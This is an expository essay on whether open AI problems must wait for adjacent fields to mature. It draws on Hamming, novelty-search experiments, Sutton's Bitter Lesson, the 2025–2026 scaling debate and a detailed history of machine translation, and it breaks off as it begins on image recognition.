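# Whether open AI problems must wait for surrounding knowledge to mature

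## The claim, the arguments for it and how cases can test it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have often worked on a problem for decades before anyone solved it, as with machine translation, recognizing objects in photographs and proving theorems by computer. Other problems, such as giving a robot the dexterity of a human hand, are still open. Researchers who are stuck on a problem must decide whether to keep working on it or turn to other work until the surrounding knowledge has matured.

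Some researchers argue that certain AI problems lie many unproven steps beyond present knowledge. They think most effort spent on these problems now is wasted, and would rather put it into neighbouring fields, where it would supply the missing steps. Others reply that direct attempts, backed by more data and faster computers, usually succeed first, or that the attempts themselves produce the missing knowledge. Both sides can cite famous successes, which is one reason the disagreement has lasted.

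### The claim and its three versions

An *inferential step* is an intermediate result, not yet known, that researchers must establish before they can solve an open problem. A *direct attack* is research whose stated aim is to solve the problem. An *adjacent field* is a body of research that has other aims but turns out to produce results researchers need to solve the problem.

The claim has two parts: several inferential steps lie between present knowledge and the solution, and people in adjacent fields would establish those steps sooner or with fewer resources than people attacking the problem directly. The first part can be true while the second is false. Even if a problem is five steps away, a direct attack may still be worthwhile if it reveals those steps. So a problem staying open for fifty years does not by itself show that those who advised waiting were right.

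An open problem may also be waiting for different things: an idea, data or measurement, or computing power. It needs an idea if nobody knows a method that would work at any budget. It needs data or measurement if a suitable method exists but there is nothing to train it on, or no agreed way to tell a better system from a worse one. It needs computing power if people have the method and the data but cannot afford to run them at the necessary scale. The claim is strictly about knowledge only when an idea is missing. Data and computing power are resources, and people can often get more of them without any new theory, by paying or by waiting for prices to fall.

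Observers can easily mistake a lack of supporting inventions and computing power for a flaw in an idea. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network, which is a program made of many simple adjustable units that learns its settings from data. By 1971, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, hand-coded rules had won out over this approach. Yet today's language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, are essentially enormous stacks of such units. Rosenblatt's basic idea was sound, though a reader in 1971 could reasonably have concluded otherwise. It needed later inventions and vastly larger machines to work well.

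Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, made a similar point about the 1990s. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that people then had good ideas but could run only demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He added that proving an idea rarely takes the largest computer of the day, and gave the example of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which needed two graphics processors.

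These examples suggest a rough test. If an old method starts to work when run on newer machines or more data, the idea was not what was missing. The test is rough because the effect of each condition depends on the others. Without data, for example, neither a good idea nor a computer ten times faster yields anything. People tend to credit whichever condition was met last, and two honest historians can name different causes for the same breakthrough.

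### Hamming's reasonable attack

In *You And Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) gave the claim its best-known practical form. Hamming had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories watching which of his colleagues did important work. He noticed that nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although success in any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. He concluded that a problem is important because there is "a reasonable attack" on it, not because of the consequences of solving it.

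Hamming did not conclude from this that researchers should simply wait. The great scientists he had observed kept 10 to 20 important problems in mind that they did not yet know how to attack. When a new idea bore on one of them, they dropped everything else to pursue it. He illustrated the danger of being slow with a story he could not vouch for. A friend from the wartime atomic laboratory at Los Alamos told him that physicists at Berkeley had already gathered the data needed to reveal nuclear fission, but were busy building more equipment and did not analyse it in time.

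People working on AI safety have since offered much the same advice. They suggest keeping a list of projects and ideas that do not work now but might work once the field changes or AI systems become more capable, and checking it from time to time. Signs that an item has become workable include substantial developments in the area over the past year, or a recent attempt that nearly succeeded. Keeping the list takes little effort, but someone must understand the open problem well enough to recognise the missing piece. That is hard without following the problem closely, so even a strategy of waiting needs a few people who do so.

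Hamming's criterion is hard to apply because people disagree about which attacks are "reasonable". Hamming's own favourite example is an argument against caution. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted a good method of coding messages but had no idea how to construct one, so he asked how well an *average* random code would perform. He proved that the average was arbitrarily good, so at least one good code must exist. Few colleagues would have called that a reasonable attack beforehand. Failed direct attacks can also produce knowledge. Hamming remarked that many scientists who could not solve a problem began to study why they could not, and got an important result that way.

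### Stepping stones and deceptive mazes

Hamming relied on biography and his own observations, whereas *Abandoning Objectives*, by the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Stanley (2011), reports experiments in evolutionary computation. In this method, a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Normally "better" means closer to the objective. Lehman and Stanley argued that this measure can steer the search into dead ends, because the intermediate results that lead to the goal may not look like progress. They called these results stepping stones. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap, which tightens when the fingers are pulled apart, so escaping begins with pushing them together. They called a problem *deceptive* when following the measure is unlikely to lead to the solution.

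Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the objective and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from all earlier candidates.

1. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour, for instance the place where a robot ends up.
2. It computes how sparse the surroundings of that behaviour *x* are: ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]. Here μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ.
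3. Candidates with a high ρ, which have done something unusual, get to reproduce. If ρ exceeds a set threshold, the behaviour also enters the archive.
4. The program compares each candidate with the goal, but only in order to know when to stop.

The main test used simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. The conventional method scored each robot by its distance from the goal at the end of a run. Novelty search scored it by how far it finished from where other robots had finished. As a control, Lehman and Stanley tried random scores. Everything else in the program stayed the same. In the harder of two mazes, the robot had to move well away from the goal before it could get there.

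| Maze | Novelty search | Distance to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

In the hard maze, then, measuring progress towards the goal was no more useful than choosing at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about three times as many trials as novelty search, averaging 56,334 against 18,274. Novelty search also did better when Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. It produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for walkers selected by distance.

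The last row of the table covers the runs with two outer walls removed. A robot could then always do something new by wandering a little further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search failed 95 times in 100, and its small lead over the conventional method was not statistically significant. The number of possible behaviours does not explain this, because performance hardly changed in another experiment where Lehman and Stanley made that number vastly larger by describing each run with 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search seems to run into trouble when new behaviours are easy to find and nothing in the surroundings forces them to be instructive.

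These results apply only partly to science. Scientists also steer by scores, such as results on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), and a score can reward work that leads nowhere. The experiments prove that such a trap is possible and show how bad it can be. But Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to be deceptive, and people disagree about how many scientific problems are like it. Successful runs in the hard maze also took about 35,000 trials each, more than any field of research could carry out if each trial were a project. A research group that stops making progress can notice this and change how it measures progress, whereas the program had to keep the measure it started with.

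The experiment also differs from the claim because people in adjacent fields are not searching for novelty. They have their own objectives, and pursuing those may not produce the intermediate results that someone else needs. The maze results support the view that the route to a solution may run through places that look irrelevant, but they give much less support to the view that neighbouring fields will pass through those places. Lehman and Stanley warned readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better", and suggested using it to find approximate solutions and then using objective-based search to refine them. In research policy, that would mean exploring widely at first and attacking the problem directly once something nearly works, which is close to what Hamming recommended.

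### The rival view: "The Bitter Lesson"

The most influential case against waiting for neighbouring fields comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over seventy years of AI research, Sutton observed that researchers have often tried to build human knowledge into their programs. In his account, this always helps in the short term, but in the long run the gains level off and the approach even holds up progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies more computation through search and learning. He attributed this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computation, which makes a difference over periods only slightly longer than a typical research project.

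His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, programs that used search and learned by playing against themselves succeeded at Go. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Vision researchers had written programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks later displaced those programs.

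If Sutton is right, the advice to wait has at least one flaw, which is that solving the problem may not require an adjacent field's knowledge of the subject matter. A speech engineer in 1970 who waited for the science of the vocal tract to mature would have been waiting for knowledge that the winning systems hardly used.

His examples are weaker evidence against the more general claim that ideas can be missing. The winning systems also depended on ideas: statistical models of sequences for speech, self-play for Go, and, for vision, convolution, which applies the same small filter across a whole image. Sutton allows for this when he says that computing power became available *and* that people found a way to use it well. He distinguishes knowledge about the domain, which he thinks researchers should leave out of their programs, from knowledge about how to search and learn, which he regards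 as essential. Someone who thinks a problem must wait for a better learning method can therefore accept the whole essay. Sutton's choice of cases is also open to question, because he picked four fields in which computation had already succeeded and didn't discuss problems where larger computers had not yet helped.

### Sutskever, Amodei and the evidence of 2026

The current argument in AI is about *scaling*, which means improving a system by using the same kind of method with more data, computing power or parameters (the adjustable settings of the network). In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and argued that research was about to matter most again. The supply of text for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is finite. He thinks a more fundamental problem is that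 the models generalise far worse than people do, whereas a teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours.

Sutskever argues that evolution can't fully explain this. It has given people excellent eyesight and control of movement, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that human learning follows some principle that machine learning lacks. He said he had opinions about what the principle was but would not describe it, which leaves outsiders little to examine. A few days later he qualified his remarks. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he said scaling would keep delivering improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing.

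Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took the other side in February 2026. He told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, the "Big Blob of Compute". The hypothesis is that clever new techniques matter little and about seven things matter a great deal: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two methods of keeping training numerically stable. Most of these are resources, but the objective and the stability methods are technical knowledge, so even this hypothesis leaves some room for ideas.

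Amodei agreed that it is puzzling that language models train on trillions of words when no person ever hears that many, but he guessed that this probably does not matter. In his account, the early model GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly, and its successor GPT-2 began to generalise once OpenAI trained it on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to generalise in the same way as companies extend it from mathematics contests to many kinds of task. He still had doubts about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

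Both men expect more computing power to bring better models, and both accept that people learn from far less data than models do. They disagree about whether that gap will eventually block progress or stop mattering once models are trained broadly enough. Testing models on tasks unlike anything in their training, especially tasks that nobody can grade automatically, could help show who is right.

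Later events in 2026 went against any suggestion that pretraining had run its course. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and recent models have brought it below 0.8. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line to these figures for the research organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. Sutskever gave his interview near the end of the slower period. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concluded from the data that pretraining was still improving models.

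However, a falling curve does not show what made it fall. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought that a very large part of the speed-up in AI research came from using computing power more efficiently, not from using more of it. Such efficiency gains usually come from ideas, and Pachocki expects more of them. He wrote that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. The measurements also come from a single dataset, drawn from OpenAI's own code, so they provide little direct evidence about learning to drive.

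The abilities that came with the lower figures surprised even the models' developers. Pachocki wrote that nobody could have told in advance which skills would appear at which level. The most striking examples are the mathematical results of 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credits to Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge. These results support Amodei's side, at least in a field where computers can check the answers. Sutskever has not given up on large computers either. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reported in July that the chip maker Nvidia was investing in his company and that the deal should increase its training capacity tenfold. Sutskever explained that he had research worth scaling, so if he has found his missing idea, he now needs the computing power to prove it.

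### An illustration with waiting times

When a problem is several steps from a solution, how much that distance matters depends on how the steps are arranged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a solution requires five missing results and that each has an exponential waiting time with a mean of 5 years. The chance of finding a given missing result in the coming year is then the same however long people have already looked.

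If each result depends on the one before, the waits add up to an average of 5 × 5 = 25 years. If five groups can work on the five results at once, the last result arrives after about 11.4 years on average. With five searches running, the first success takes an average of 5/5 = 1 year. Four searches then remain, so the next success takes another 5/4 years on average, and the last three take a further 5/3, 5/2 and 5 years.

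If AI makes four of the five steps ten times faster, those four take half a year each on average. Done in sequence, the five steps then take 4 × 0.5 + 5 = 7 years.

| Arrangement | Average wait | Chance of a solution within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 25 years | 5% |
| In parallel | 11.4 years | 48% |
| In sequence, four steps ten times faster | 7 years | 79% |
| In parallel, four steps ten times faster | 5.1 years | 86% |

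The speed-up is large, but the one slow step takes 5 of the remaining 7 years, so making the other four instantaneous would save only 2 more. The slow step might be an experiment on physical equipment, or a result that no computer can check, the kind Amodei was unsure about. Someone forecasting a solution would do better to look for the step AI cannot speed up than to estimate how much faster it makes the others.

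The arithmetic can support either waiting or starting now. If the steps must be done strictly in order, people who work on the fifth result today are wasting their time, which is the case for waiting. But a long sequence is a reason to start on the first step early, since no later spending can make up for the delay. The illustration also assumes that someone knows what the steps are and that every step is necessary. Sutton's examples suggest that a direct attack on a problem can sometimes succeed without steps that everyone thought were necessary.

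### Putting the claim to the test

General arguments of this sort run out fairly quickly, and the history of particular problems has to do the rest. Eight problems offer a test. Machine translation, image recognition, common-sense reasoning, protein structure and machine-proved mathematics are largely settled. Resistance to adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a system), robot dexterity and the alignment of AI systems with human intentions remain open. Four questions apply to each of them:

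1. How did people first attack the problem directly?
2. What did observers at the time say was missing?
3. What had in fact arrived before the solution came?
4. Did anyone make that thing for this problem, or did it come from work with other aims?

For the open problems, the third question becomes what has arrived so far, and how much it has helped.

The strongest case for the claim would be one in which observers named a missing theory, people in an adjacent field later supplied it, and the solution used it. If the solution came without the theory they named, the observers were wrong about what the problem needed, even if they were right that it was hard. If the decisive contribution was data that somebody collected for this very problem, the case favours working on the problem directly. A by-product solution, which comes from work on a different problem, supports the advice to work elsewhere,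 but only weakly if nobody could have said beforehand where "elsewhere" was.

Hindsight is most likely to distort answers to the third question. Once a solution exists, it is easy to pick out the earlier results that led to it and arrange them into a chain that looks inevitable. But most of what precedes a breakthrough is not an enabling condition, meaning something that had to exist before the solution worked. Comparisons give better evidence, such as an earlier attempt that had everything except the supposed condition and failed, or a rival system that succeeded without it. For the second question, what observers wrote before the solution is much better evidence than what people later recall having expected.

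A collection of solved problems is biased toward persistence, because in each case some final attempt worked. It is also biased toward waiting, because that attempt nearly always used something from another field. Hamming conceded a related flaw in his own evidence on whether the struggle to do great work is worth it. He had asked only people who had succeeded, and he called this "a biased sample".

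Including three open problems helps somewhat, but all eight problems are famous. Problems that people abandoned early leave few records, and problems solved at the first direct attempt never become known as open. The eight cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often waiting works, but they can show whether it has ever worked and whether people were waiting for an idea, a body of data or a faster computer.

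## Machine translation and the 1966 advice to build up linguistics first

Machine translation means using a computer to turn a text in one language into a usable text in another, without human help. The 1966 advice on it is the clearest case of an official body telling a government to build up a neighbouring field first. That year, a committee of the United States National Academy of Sciences reported that it saw no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation, and recommended supporting linguistics as a science. The committee was right that success was a long way off, but the methods that eventually worked drew little from linguistics.

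### The demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. Leon Dostert, who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, was behind the project. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that Dostert went to the field's first conference in 1952 as a sceptic and left convinced. He decided that a small working experiment would be more useful than trying to solve a large part of the problem in theory.

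The program had only six rules and a vocabulary of 250 Russian stems and endings. Dictionary entries carried numbered tags that triggered the rules. In the phrase "gyeneral mayor", for example, a tag on the second word made the machine check for a matching tag on the first. If it found one, it printed the two words in reverse order, as "major general". Other rules chose between two English equivalents, or added or dropped a word. Most of the sixty or so sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content". A few were more general, like "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

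The designers also wanted to show that the machine could handle ambiguity. The Russian stem *ugl-* can belong to the word for coal or the word for angle, and the program picked the right one each time. But it needed no knowledge of the subject matter to resolve such ambiguities. It could tell the two words apart by their endings, since *uglya* is coal and *ugla* is angle, and it needed only a tag on the preceding word to choose between "about" and "of" for the preposition *o*.

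Dostert forecast that in five years, perhaps three, computers might be translating several languages in important fields. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, and Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported a similar estimate for scientific and technical literature in general. On those figures, the vocabulary would grow eightyfold and the rules only about seventeenfold. This assumes the old rules keep working as words are added, but each new word also brings new meanings and new combinations with existing words.

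### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was the first person to hold a research post in machine translation, at MIT in 1951. By the end of the decade he was its best-known critic. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he based his case on a very short story: Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

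Suppose that "pen" has just two meanings, a writing implement and an enclosure where small children play. Many languages use different words for these, so a translator has to choose. If a sentence says that a toy box is in the pen, every reader chooses the playpen at once. Readers know roughly how big these objects are, and a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that neither grammar nor the surrounding words as such settle the choice. He claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make it, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

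Bar-Hillel was criticizing an idea of the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that the words on either side of an ambiguous word would settle its meaning if one looked at enough of them. Bar-Hillel replied that this holds for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge, and that Weaver was wrong to extend it to machines.

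Colleagues asked him why one could not simply give the machine the knowledge. He answered that this would take a universal encyclopedia, an idea he thought hardly deserved discussion. The facts people know are in a sense infinite in number. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right moment.

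Bar-Hillel also warned against being impressed by partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program that left only four words undecided, with three renderings each, would cut these to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. But the remaining choices are the hard ones, and he expected the last 20% of the work to take many times the effort of the first 80%.

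Bar-Hillel wanted machines and human editors to share the work of translation, and he thought this could soon be commercially worthwhile. He did not conclude that everyone should wait for a theory of world knowledge. In his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, he warned researchers against overrating statistics, which turned out to be the wrong advice. He also doubted, correctly, that any machine unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate consistently well. By 1962 he counted himself in a growing minority who held that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators' work, even for scientific texts.

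### What ALPAC found and recommended

Three American agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency, had been funding machine translation for about a decade when they asked for outside advice. This led to the creation of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed human editors, and its edited translations cost more than ordinary human ones and took slightly longer.

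The committee cited a study in which people read Russian physics papers in English and then answered questions. Readers of raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The committee also printed samples from four systems of the time. These were harder to read than the 1954 sentences because they came from a real article on space biology. One system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs, literally "sea pigs", as "maritime piglets".

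Much of the report was about economics. The government had plenty of translators, and nobody urgently needed machine translation. One agency had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Its translations cost $16 per thousand words of English, while the Air Force's edited machine output cost $36 per thousand words of Russian. The committee estimated that the government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work over ten years.

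It recommended spending on practical improvements to translation, starting with better ways to evaluate it, and on computational linguistics. This field uses computers to study language, including work on parsing, sentence structure, meaning and statistics. It advised agencies to support linguistics "as science" and not judge it by any foreseeable contribution to translation. Pierce later put the cost of this support at $2.5 to $3 million a year, spread over four or five centres. He wanted large-scale work because small experiments had proved "seriously deceptive".

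In a letter that ALPAC quoted, Victor Yngve, who led the MIT project, gave the plainest version of the argument about missing knowledge. He was sure that fully automatic translation would come one day, but it required basic knowledge that nobody had, and he thought nobody could predict how long finding it would take. ALPAC agreed that research should continue for the sake of science, and expected that a deeper knowledge of language would eventually help machines assist translators. This reasoning is very close to the claim about inferential steps, though a committee that saw an urgent need for translation might have given different advice on the same evidence.

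ALPAC's account of the previous decade partly contradicts the advice. It wrote that by far the most important result of the work on translation had been its effect on linguistics. Linguists had believed that most ordinary sentences were grammatically unambiguous, until parsing programs revealed ambiguities everywhere. If that is right, the direct attempt at machine translation led to discoveries in linguistics even though it failed. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, remarks that people would now dispute how much linguistics owed to machine translation.

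The report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and Hutchins recalls that interest in the subject became almost shameful. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) counted only a few American institutions that still had projects. But the field was already shrinking before the report. Washington, Michigan and Harvard had closed their projects by 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. A group in Texas carried on until 1975. The $20 million figure may be too high, because it included computer equipment and research abroad. Hutchins puts the sum for American research nearer $12–13 million.

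### Translation by counting

The method that revived the field came from speech recognition. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM had spent the 1970s and 1980s treating speech as a message sent over a noisy line. The speaker has a sentence in mind, and the listener has to guess it from the sound alone. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Peter Brown, Jelinek and their colleagues applied the same idea to translating French into English. They pretended that whoever wrote a French sentence had been thinking of an English one, which came out garbled as French.

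The best guess is the *e* with the highest probability given *f*. By Bayes' rule,

P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f).

Since *f* is fixed, P(f) is the same for every candidate and can be ignored. The program therefore chooses *e* to maximise P(e)P(f|e). P(e), the language model, measures how likely *e* is as an English sentence and can be estimated from English text alone. P(f|e), the translation model, measures how likely *f* is as a French translation of *e*.

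Take the French sentence "J'ai faim", and suppose a simple word-by-word translation model. The numbers are invented.

| English candidate | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have hunger | 2 in a billion | 0.4 | 0.8 in a billion |
| I am hungry | 400 in a billion | 0.1 | 40 in a billion |

The translation model scores "I have hunger" higher than "I am hungry", because *ai* normally corresponds to "have". But English speakers hardly ever say "I have hunger", so the overall score for "I am hungry" is 50 times higher. The program translates the idiom correctly without any rule about hunger.

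IBM built its translation model without a dictionary, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. Suppose the collection had only two pairs, "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur". The program starts with no information about which words belong together, so it divides each French word equally between the two English words opposite it. Across both pairs, "the" receives one full share of *la* but only half a share each of *maison* and *fleur*, so the estimated probability that "the" produces *la* rises to 1/2. The program then divides the words again using the new estimates, and repeats. The estimate for "the" and *la* rises to 0.60, then 0.69, and keeps climbing towards 1. As more of *la* is assigned to "the", more of *maison* is assigned to "house".

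With a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the early system produced acceptable translations of 48% of 73 test sentences. In *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), Brown and colleagues described five increasingly detailed models of this kind and trained them on about 1.8 million sentence pairs. They noted that their methods contained very little linguistics and gave this as a reason to expect the methods to work for other languages.

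In 1966, computing power would probably have been a bigger obstacle to statistical translation than text. The IBM group extracted about three million sentence pairs from the parliamentary records, or roughly 120 million words at 20 words a sentence. Bar-Hillel had put the cost of typing text into a computer at a quarter to half a cent a word, so the whole collection would have cost $300,000 to $600,000, at most 3% of what ALPAC said the government had spent. One of IBM's experiments used 9,000 words in each language, so a full table of word pairs would have 81 million entries. The IBM 7094, a leading scientific computer of the early 1960s, held 32,768 machine words in its main memory. Weaver had suggested statistical methods in 1949, but Brown and colleagues thought the computers of his day had doomed any such attempt. The mathematics for estimating such models was also only taking shape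 in the late 1960s, partly at a research institute that worked on codebreaking.

### From neural networks to language models

Statistical systems improved through the 2000s as researchers began translating short phrases instead of single words and collected more text. Neural networks then overtook them within about three years. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le used one network to compress the source sentence into a list of numbers and a second to produce the translation from it. On a standard English–French test, their system scored 34.8 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a statistical system.

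Squeezing a long sentence into one list works badly. Also in 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced a mechanism, now called attention, with which the network computes how much weight to give each source word for each word it writes. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a team mostly at Google built the transformer, a network made almost entirely out of attention. It beat the best previous English–German results by more than 2 BLEU points, and nearly all of today's language models are based on it. Working directly on translation thus produced knowledge that the rest of AI turned out to need.

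Language models now dominate machine translation, the field they came from. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main annual comparison of systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 60 systems, with professional annotators judging the output for 15 language pairs. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on top in 14 of them, while the human translations reached the top group in only six. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amsterdam team's entry in all 23 translation directions open to it. The team used language models to generate candidate translations and then to choose the best one by voting.

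The change is recent. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined earlier WMT campaigns in which annotators had scored human translations alongside machine translations. The human version ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. Some of these human translations were poor, with at least one error in 19% to 87% of segments depending on the pair, so a machine that outranks them is not necessarily better than a very good translator. Still, the prediction that machines would never come close has failed. Language models also acquired much of the worldly knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought no machine could have, though they did so by training on text rather than from an encyclopedia.

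Translation quality is lower for languages with less text. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) averaged the human scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the highest-rated translation of each WMT25 paragraph. For translations from English, the average was 98.9 for Chinese and 98.4 for Japanese, but 88.9 for Estonian and 83.4 for Icelandic. While preparing material for 2026, they also had seven models translate the same documents and used automatic quality measures to choose the best translation of each. For Kazakh, 54 of the 198 chosen translations were in another language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in another language, mostly Ukrainian. The measures had given high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Adding a penalty for this reduced the number to zero, which shows that the models had also produced usable translations.

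### The wrong neighbour

ALPAC judged that useful machine translation was far off and that research should build up linguistics first. The first judgement holds up well. IBM's group first published on statistical translation in 1988, 22 years after the report, and neural systems took about half a century to come into wide use. More money for the rule-writing projects of 1966 would probably not have shortened the wait much. It is harder to say whether the wait had to be so long, because IBM's speech group was already using the essential formula in the 1970s, when hardly anyone in the United States had money to try it on translation.

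The second judgement was mostly wrong. The committee looked to linguistics for the missing knowledge because translation is about language. Machine translation advanced instead through a method from speech recognition, text from a bilingual parliament, much faster computers and, later, neural networks. This was hard to foresee. Pierce, the committee's chairman, had advised against working directly on translation, and in 1969 he also advised against speech recognition, the field that would supply the method. His letter *Whither Speech Recognition?* compared the field's attraction to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. A government that followed him on both points and funded linguistics generously would still have lacked the ideas that IBM used.

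This weakens the advice to wait more than it weakens the diagnosis behind it. People tend to name the neighbouring field that shares the problem's subject matter, much as Sutton found that AI researchers trusted knowledge of the domain. The useful field here shared the problem's mathematical form, since both involve recovering a hidden sentence from indirect evidence. Few people in 1966 would have thought to look for such a field.

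Linguists can fairly reply that ALPAC asked that nobody judge linguistics by its contribution to translation, so it is odd to fault the field for contributing little. Systems built on linguistic rules were also useful long before statistical ones were ready. From 1977 the Canadian system Météo translated weather bulletins, a narrow kind of text in which few words are ambiguous. Statistical systems later benefited from linguistics too. In 2005 Michael Collins, Philipp Koehn and Ivona Kučerová used a parser to put German sentences into something like English word order before translating them, which raised the BLEU score from 25.2 to 26.8. Parsers of this kind learn from treebanks, collections of sentences whose grammar linguists have marked by hand. The gain did not last, because neural systems then learned word order without such help.

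ALPAC's work on evaluation has lasted better. The study of translation quality it commissioned from one of its members, the psychologist John Carroll, influenced many later evaluations, and WMT still relies on trained people who mark each error in a text. Automatic measures are not yet reliable enough to use alone. Kocmi and colleagues report that one system at WMT25 came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair but did considerably worse with human judges. Kim and colleagues tested eight automatic measures and found that none reliably detected when a name in the reference translation was swapped for another, such as Pablo Picasso for Vicente Siso.

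Linguistics should matter most for translating languages with almost no written text. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a grammar book for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, and asked them to translate. The models did surprisingly well, though not as well as a person who had learned from the same book. Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested the book's grammatical explanations separately from its example sentences, and found that nearly all of the improvement from the book came from the examples and their translations. A linguist had collected those sentences in the field, so the models still depended on linguistics, though far more for its data than its theory.

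## Image recognition before and after ImageNet

Image recognition means having a computer name the objects in a photograph. When ALPAC reported on translation in 1966, nobody had the method that would eventually work. Image recognition researchers had the main parts of their winning method by 1989, but it did not beat other approaches on large collections of ordinary photographs until 2012. The case is therefore a good test of whether a field lacked ideas or lacked data and computing power.

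### One summer at MIT

In July 1966 the artificial intelligence group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) assigned its summer workers to computer vision. In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) divided the work among eleven people. Their programs would first sort the regions of a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos". They would then describe each region by its colour, texture, size and outline, and finally name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. For July, Papert planned scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

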